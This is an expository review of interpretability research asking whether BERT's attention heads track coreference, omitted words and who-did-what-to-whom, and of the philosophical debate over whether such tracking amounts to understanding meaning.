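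The researchers trained a small classifier on the outputs of all layers of BERT, RoBERTa and a newer related model, DeBERTa, while keeping the models' parameters fixed. Across six tasks, replacing every matrix lowered the original score by an average of 8%. Replacing half of them usually made little difference. The table gives the results for the base version of RoBERTa, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. In the last row, the matrices contain only zeros, which amounts to removing the heads.

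| Attention matrices | Acceptability | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Inference | Names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Averaged | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Attention raises the score for recognising names from 0.57 to 0.92, a gain of 0.35, and fixed patterns alone account for 0.32 of it. For judging whether a sentence is acceptable, fixed patterns account for 0.22 of a gain of 0.38. Judging acceptability therefore depends considerably more than recognising names on how attention changes with the particular sentence.

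None of the six tasks requires the model to resolve pronouns or omissions, and some need very little attention of any kind. Removing all heads lowered the paraphrase score by only 0.05. Hassid and colleagues found that replacing the matrices reduced performance more in the better models, which suggests that those models made more use of text-specific attention.

Averaging the matrices harmed masked-word prediction, the task on which BERT was pretrained, much more. It raised the log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by between 1 and 1.5 for the three model families, but by only 0.44 for ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot replaced words. Hassid and colleagues infer that the other models are highly specialised in masked-word prediction and so adapt poorly to a changed architecture, not that the task needs more attention. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task to begin with, so its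 performance had less room to fall. The result does not establish how much BERT's text-specific attention matters in pretraining.

### Tracing a pronoun through a generative model

Recent causal studies mostly use activation patching, which swaps information between two runs of a model instead of removing heads. Researchers choose two texts that differ in one relevant word, run the model on both, and save its internal values, or activations. They then run the model on the first text again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the second run. If the prediction changes, that activation carries information the prediction depends on. Because the replacement comes from a normal run, patching disturbs the network less than setting a head to zero.

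Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used the method to study how Qwen3-1.7B, a generative language model with 28 layers, chooses between singular and plural pronouns. In one kind of text, such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", "them" is a likely next word. In the other kind, a bike replaced the sister, which favours "her". They made 300 texts of each kind and kept the pairs for which the model predicted a plural. They measured the effect of a patch as the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45, for example, is an effect of −25%.

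Dang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction. They patched the attention of whole layers while restoring the original activations elsewhere, and found that only layer 23 affected the prediction directly. Within that layer, heads 23-12 and 23-13, which they call pronoun selection heads, had the strongest effect. From the final word "at", both heads attended to Mary and the sister in the plural texts. In the bike texts, 23-12 attended mainly to Mary.

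Next they patched the queries, keys and values of these heads separately. Changing the query at "at" made no difference, but changing the key or value at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of a plural. The vector at "sister" must therefore already contain something that favours "them" when it reaches layer 23.

To find out where this information came from, they patched the paths from earlier heads to the value at "sister". Heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21 had an effect, and head 17-9 had the strongest. From "at", this head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but if "with" replaces "and", it hardly attends to the second person. The researchers conclude that the head identifies which people form a group.

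The patching is stronger evidence for the connection between the heads than for this description of 17-9. The model processes text from left to right, so the information a head gathers at the word "at" cannot change the vector at the earlier word "sister". Whatever 17-9 contributes at "sister" must come from its row for that word, which the description does not cover.

Head 13-6 attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary", much like head 5-4 in BERT. It accounted for about 25% of the difference in probability. So a head whose weights match coreference also affects the choice of pronoun, which attention weights alone can't show. Dang and colleagues are unsure whether the circuit is used only for coreference. They also didn't examine the feed-forward networks in detail, although one in a late layer had a strong effect.

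### Copying a concept or the last pronoun

A head can also help produce the right pronoun without tracking who is meant. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested models on short texts about two people. In one text, the first sentence describes a technician and uses "he", and the second describes a customer and uses "she". The third returns to the technician, with a gap where the pronoun belongs. A model can retrieve the pronoun that goes with the technician, or it can repeat the most recent one, which is wrong here.

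To find the heads responsible for each strategy, the researchers swapped the first two sentences and patched one head at a time between the two versions. They classed a head as copying the concept (the technician together with a pronoun) if patching it raised the probability of the technician's pronoun, and as copying the word if patching it raised the probability of the customer's pronoun. They used 50 examples to find the heads and another 50 to test the effect of removing them. The table shows the results for concept-copying heads.

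| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

In the first three models, a small group of heads is clearly necessary. In Llama-8B, removing the selected heads did no more damage than removing random ones, so the function is probably spread over many heads.

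Copying the last pronoun was generally less concentrated in a few heads. Removing 72 heads from OLMo-1B lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, but removing 61 from OLMo-13B hardly changed it. In Qwen-7B, removing one head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the two strategies compete and that the model can follow the wrong one.

Even the concept-copying heads may not follow the text. In the example, the text gives the technician the pronoun "he", which is also the stereotypical one. The researchers modelled the pronoun choices of ten models as a mixture of three influences, which were the pronoun given in the text, the last pronoun and the stereotype. The mixture closely matched the models' choices, with similarities between 0.915 and 0.995 (1 is perfect). Leaving out both the last pronoun and the stereotype usually hurt the fit most, while leaving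 out the pronoun given in the text made little difference. To show causally that a head helps with pronouns, researchers therefore still need examples in which the last pronoun and the stereotype give the wrong answer.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

Activation patching requires carefully matched texts and an idea of what to look for. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *Causal Head Gating* that needs only examples of a task. It gives each head a gate between 0 and 1, keeps the model's parameters fixed, and adjusts the gates to make the correct text more probable. Since the heads themselves can't change, roles can't move between them as they did in Voita and colleagues' pruning.

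A gate may end up open just because closing it would make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore continue fitting the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | performance falls |
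| Interfering | low | low | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | no change |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. On syntax tasks, about 63% of heads were irrelevant and 26% were facilitating in a typical run. But the roles varied greatly between runs. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.2% were facilitating in all ten. If either of two heads is enough for a task, different runs may keep different heads.

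Results were more stable on mathematical problems, where 38.3% of the smallest model's heads were facilitating in every run. Heads that earlier patching methods had identified also tended to get high facilitation scores, so the two approaches broadly agree. But the gates show only that a head matters for a task, not what it computes. For many heads, whether the model uses them depends on which other heads are active.

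### What carries over to BERT

The head numbers from these studies don't apply to BERT, and the circuits may not exist there in the same form. A generative model has to predict the next pronoun at the end of the text, so a late head that gathers information about the candidates directly helps the prediction. BERT, by contrast, usually receives the pronoun as part of its input. Dang and colleagues found similar circuits in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT2-medium, but both also process text from left to right. Trinley and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models and note that models of BERT's type behave very differently on the same kind of text.

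The methods can be applied to the napkin dialogue. One could mask "She" and run pretrained Chinese BERT twice, once with "my daughter" and once with "my son". The Chinese words for "daughter" and "son" both have two characters, and written Chinese distinguishes "she" (她) from "he" (他). If patching a layer-12 head's output at the mask from the second run into the first makes 她 less likely, the model uses that head to choose the pronoun. One would also need dialogues that mention both a son and a daughter, to rule out a head that only passes on the gender of the nearest person.

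To test whether the rewriting system uses what a head shows, one could replace the head's attention weights between "My daughter" and "She" with weights typical of unrelated words, and see whether the U-Net still makes the substitution. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of six heads with twelve does not answer this question, because they trained a separate system for each number of heads.

Graichen and colleagues searched for studies of grammar in language models up to July 2025 and included 337 papers, which contain 3,074 separate results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of these results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. But only 19% of the studies used interventions, and researchers studied coreference and ellipsis much less than topics such as agreement and parts of speech.

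Among 147 studies that used classifiers to look for grammatical information inside models, 85% found it. The success rate was similar for all kinds of grammar, even though the models' performance clearly varied from one kind to another. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further evidence that finding information in a model is not a reliable sign that the model uses it.

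## What the heads show about understanding meaning

Zhang and colleagues took the link between "My daughter" and "She" as a sign that a head has semantic ability. An argument from such links to the claim that BERT understands some of what it reads needs four premises:

1. BERT's heads line up with coreference and omission.
2. Shallow cues, such as repetition and nearness, do not explain this.
3. The model uses what the heads show.
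4. Tracking such relations is at least part of understanding.

The first premise is well supported for coreference in head 5-4 of English BERT. Support is weaker for the last layer, where the evidence is the average attention weights of one Chinese model. The second premise is unproven, because attention weights do only slightly better than simple rules or guessing when gender and distance don't show what a pronoun refers to. Nobody has tested the third premise for BERT's coreference and omission heads, though interventions in generative models show that some similar heads affect which pronoun the model chooses.

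Experiments on heads cannot settle the fourth premise by themselves, because it depends on what counts as understanding.

### Relations, roles and reference

A reader who connects "She" with "My daughter" in the napkin dialogue has tracked a relation between words. A reader who also knows that the daughter eats the napkins has represented who did what to whom, which linguists describe with thematic roles. The daughter is the agent, who acts, and the napkins are the patient, which the action affects. A reader who could find the daughter and the napkins in a room has connected the words to the world.

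A program or a person can have one of these abilities without another. A program could replace every "she" with the right name without keeping any record of who ate what. Anyone who reads "the blick daxed the wug" knows that the blick did the daxing, even without knowing what a blick or a wug is.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a paper on whether language models can refer to things, distinguishes several ways a word's meaning might be grounded, including referential, sensorimotor and relational grounding. Relational grounding concerns how words or internal representations relate to one another. Attention weights connect positions in a text, so they can give direct evidence only of relational grounding.

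### Coreference as a test of understanding

Researchers have tested language systems on coreference since the 1960s. They reason, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) explains, that a reader who cannot tell whom a pronoun refers to has not understood the sentence. Failing such a test therefore reveals a limit in a system's understanding, but passing shows less, because a system may have one ability that understanding requires and still fall well short of understanding.

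Porada also doubts that the usual tests all measure the same thing. Datasets define coreference differently, for example in how they treat expressions that could refer to a whole kind. He compared seven datasets and found that models' results often varied with these definitions, and that the ranking of models could change between datasets. When he gave five coreference systems the same underlying language model, most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared.

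In their studies of attention heads, Clark and colleagues, Webster and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each used a different standard for coreference, and a head could do well by one standard and badly by another.

Resolving coreference often requires judging which event is more plausible. If Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and "he" had less time to get ready for school, "he" is probably Robert. Porada then tested whether models judge plausibility consistently when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. They often did not. For example, a model could rate a person breathing as highly plausible and a dentist breathing as implausible. The models tested included RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT, so the result is more relevant to BERT than to current systems. It also suggests that a model can correctly link "he" to "Robert" without a consistent understanding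 of the situation.

### Who did what to whom

*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that BERT's heads capture more than links between words. The researchers asked whether learning to predict words is enough for a model to tell agents from patients. In their first experiment, they compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with four variants. They measured the similarity between the vectors at [CLS] in BERT, and at the final period in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. About 120 people also rated how similar the sentences were.

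| Variant | Same roles as the original? | Similarity rank in all four models | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | no | 1 | low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | yes | 2 | high |
| The attorney rescued the writer | yes | 3 | high |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | no | 4 | low |

In every model, the sentence with the roles swapped, which has the opposite meaning, was closest to the original. People rated it no higher than the last variant, which changes the words, structure and roles. Shared words may explain much of the models' ranking, since the swapped sentence has exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Denning and colleagues reply that two function words should not matter so much to a system that represents roles robustly.

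Their second experiment removed this confound. It used 12 sentence structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure also appeared with the man and the woman exchanged, and 50 such sets made 1,200 sentences. The researchers trained a classifier on ten structures to decide whether two sentences from the same set had the same agent, then tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 66 ways of choosing the two test structures. A rule based on "by" or on the first noun would therefore fail. Plausibility would not help either, because a man can give milk to a woman as easily as she can give it to him.

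Accuracy with the models' vectors was mostly below 60%, and guessing gives 50%. The best layer was in GPT-2, and its accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% depending on which structures were in the test.

The researchers then analysed attention, but only in BERT, because the other models cannot attend to later words. They took the attention weights between the subject, verb, direct object and indirect object, which form 12 directed pairs. They excluded the two pairs between the verb and the direct object, which involve neither the agent nor the patient, leaving ten weights per sentence. They gave each of the 144 heads its own classifier, which received the ten weights from each of the two sentences, and applied a Bonferroni correction across all 144 tests.

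Many heads passed. The best, head 5 in layer 11, was 79% accurate. Its accuracy fell only from 80% for pairs with the most similar structures to 78% for pairs with the least similar. If the researchers count layers from 1, as Clark and colleagues do, this head is in the second-to-last layer.

Its weights also distinguish agents from patients without a classifier. The verb and the direct object both gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, and patients gave more weight to agents than agents gave to patients. This held in most of the structures, whether the agent was the subject or came at the end after "by". This is considerably stronger evidence against an explanation based on shallow cues than any available for coreference.

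It is surprising that roles can be detected in ten weights but not in a vector of 768 numbers. Denning and colleagues consider several explanations. The model may use roles briefly to adjust the vectors of other words and then keep only the effect. They find this unlikely, since sentences with the same roles should still have more similar vectors. The vectors may instead record roles separately for each verb, such as "puller" and "pulled", or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Roles may also be prominent only when they match what is plausible, or the researchers may have looked at the wrong tokens.

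The last explanation has some independent support. Papadimitriou and colleagues could read grammatical role from the vectors of the nouns themselves, even in sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Denning and colleagues got similar results to their main ones when they averaged over all tokens, but an average can hide roles. Suppose that BERT adds a vector *a* to the agent and a vector *p* to the patient:

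$$(\text{man}+a)+(\text{woman}+p) = (\text{man}+p)+(\text{woman}+a)$$

The total is the same whoever gives the milk. The two studies also differ in that Papadimitriou and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier and tested subjects and objects rather than agents and patients.

Denning and colleagues infer that thematic roles help BERT predict masked words. For example, a waiter probably "served" a patron, while a patron may have "tipped" a waiter. Denning and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether these heads influence such predictions, so the third premise is unresolved for thematic roles as well.

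### Sentence patterns that carry meaning

In construction grammar, a family of linguistic theories, sentence patterns have meanings of their own. "He fought his way to the top" describes progress along a path, although "fight" is not a verb of motion. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether BERT distinguishes this pattern from three others: "She painted the wall red", "He pushed the cart into the garage" and "She gave him a book". They collected 200 sentences of each kind from fiction and ran them through BERT-base without fine-tuning.

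For each head, they added up the attention that a word received from all the others. They then measured how well this sum separates two patterns, *a* and *b*, with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\mu_a-\mu_b)^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

If the object receives 1.2 on average in one pattern and 0.8 in the other, with a variance of 0.04 in both, the ratio is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. If the variance is 0.16 in both, the ratio is 0.5.

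Attention to the object separated the patterns best, followed by attention to the verb, and both signals were strongest in layers 4 to 7. Attention to the subject and [CLS] differed little between patterns. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT's attention specialises in the relation between verb and object. However, their sums do not include where the attention came from, so the results cannot show that the verb and the object attend to each other.

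Surface cues may also explain the separation. The object in the first pattern is always the word "way", and the researchers found their sentences by searching for particular sequences of word classes, such as a verb followed by a pronoun. They report no comparison with a classifier that has only these cues. Classifiers using the object's vector were near chance (25%) at layer 1 but above 90% at layer 2. The layer 1 result is hard to explain, because recognising the word "way" should be easy there, and doing so while guessing among the other three patterns would already give 50% accuracy.

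Even perfect recognition of these patterns would not be enough to determine who did what to whom. "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk" have the same pattern, but the giver and the recipient are swapped.

### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. What speakers communicate is about something outside language, even if only an imaginary world. By this argument, BERT would not have learned meaning even if its heads tracked coreference and roles without a mistake.

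Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies extremely well, but it has never seen anything the messages are about. When it cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander, its small talk is convincing. It can even respond to instructions for a coconut catapult with "Cool idea, great job!" But when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help. Likewise, a model trained on a vast amount of Java code, but never on an input or an output, has no information about what running the code does.

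For Bender and Koller, a head that links "She" with "My daughter" connects one form to another. They say explicitly that graphs of semantic relations within a sentence do not count as meaning, because a model might learn these from form alone. But they grant that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it.

Bender and Koller's argument covers models trained only to predict text, so it applies to pretrained BERT but not directly to the rewriting system of Zhang and colleagues, which was trained on incomplete lines paired with complete ones. Bender and Koller describe two ways to view models trained on labelled relations of this kind. The labels may give the model some information beyond form, or the model may learn to find instances of the relation without understanding the text.

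In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" refers to no object, and "aphid-sized accordion" is meaningful although no such thing exists. They hold that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only online, and people would still recognise it by its connections with letters, payment and delivery. Text contains evidence of these roles because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity.

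They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so the octopus has some of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They also argue that researchers cannot tell which meanings a model has from its architecture and training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

That makes studies of attention heads relevant, but it changes what counts as evidence. Linking "she" to "daughter" in a dialogue connects two expressions for the same person, while a conceptual role connects daughters in general with parents and children. Pandit and Hou found heads that seem to link related words such as "disease" and "infection". Such links are a confound when studying coreference, but they are closer to the evidence one would want for Piantadosi and Hill's view.

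*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human conceptual roles depend on bodily experience and social norms, so a model could copy the pattern of relations without having the same meanings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), however, cites work that maps language models' word vectors onto vision models' vectors accurately enough to retrieve visual concepts. This weakens the octopus argument because it suggests that text alone preserves much of the structure of what people see. But a mapping that researchers build between two models does not show that the language model itself connects its words to anything.

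Part of the dispute is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who distinguished an expression's reference from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. The paper argues that language models can carry something like sense even if they lack reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's view that models may have reference too. On this view, people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that uses his name, and models trained on that community's texts may inherit reference in a similar way. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

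The fourth premise is less controversial than this debate might suggest. Even by Bender and Koller's definition, a listener usually has to work out who "she" is to recover what the speaker wants to communicate, so tracking coreference is part of how people understand. The disagreement is over whether a system that tracks coreference but lacks a connection to the world understands anything.

### Two favourable readings of BERT's attention

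Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that neural networks learn to handle some of language almost as if they followed discrete rules. Her examples include two of the heads that Clark and colleagues described in BERT. One connects "its" with "plant" across five intervening tokens, and the other links pronouns to their antecedents. Training did not require the network to develop such specialised parts, so their existence suggests that grammatical relations are useful units for predicting text.

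Boleda requires that a part of this kind be "causally involved" in processing a single piece of linguistic information. Her clearest case meets this condition, since the French verb switched from past to present tense when researchers changed one neuron in a translation model. Clark and colleagues only observed BERT's attention, so their coreference head does not yet qualify. Boleda calls the evidence beyond syntax tentative and acknowledges that her definition is fuzzy. She also cites an analysis in which about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small responded to several unrelated properties, but notes that the other 10% apparently did not.

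Khovansky and Mukhanov (2026), in *Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T*, use BERT's attention to measure the semantic complexity of a text, which they define as the shortest description per token that would fix its meaning. Nobody can compute this directly, so they combine three signals into a score that rises when tokens attend less to themselves, when they attend more to [CLS], and when the heads' patterns overlap less. They tuned the measure to separate sentences by Hegel and Kant from children's stories, then tested it on technical Wikipedia articles and other children's stories.

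When word length was roughly equal, the score based on BERT's attention was higher for the technical sentence in 78.5% of pairs. The best competing measure, based on ratings of word difficulty, was higher in 65.8%. Without this control, the ratings did better, at 94.3% against 85.1% for the attention score. BERT's attention evidently varies with something about a text other than word length.

It is less clear that the heads encode meaning. The most important signal is attention to [CLS]. Removing it lowered accuracy on the tuning data from 88.8% to 57.4%. Khovansky and Mukhanov chose this signal because [CLS] summarises the sentence. But [CLS] gathers information through its own row of weights, whereas their measure adds up the weights that other tokens give to it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that such weights usually contribute little. The measure also ranked French sentences from *The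 Little Prince* above Hegel and Kant in 78% of pairs. Khovansky and Mukhanov attribute this to the extra context that an English model needs to decode French, which would mean that the score can be highest for text that BERT understands least.

They call the measure diagnostic and say it is not a causal account of the model's reasoning. It also barely reflects the last layer, which receives less than 0.2% of the weight under their tuned settings.

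### What the conclusion would mean

If all four premises were true, BERT would be able to keep track of who or what a text is about, which is one thing readers have to do. It would not follow that BERT knows what a daughter is or why eating napkins is a problem.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer a way to describe such partial abilities. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal representation. It understands the state of the world if it connects such representations into facts and updates them, and it has principled understanding if it finds a rule that unifies many facts. Linking "She" to "My daughter" could contribute to the first two levels by attaching the information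 in the dialogue about "She" to the right person.

Their criterion for representation is close to Harding's. It requires the model to use the internal state, so the third premise is indispensable. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. No comparable experiment exists for coreference in BERT's last layer, so by this standard it is too early to say that its heads represent coreference.

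They also recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, because one model can contain both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts. For example, BERT has a head that distinguishes givers from receivers in a dozen sentence structures, but fine-tuned models of its type often give the same answer when someone shuffles the question's words.
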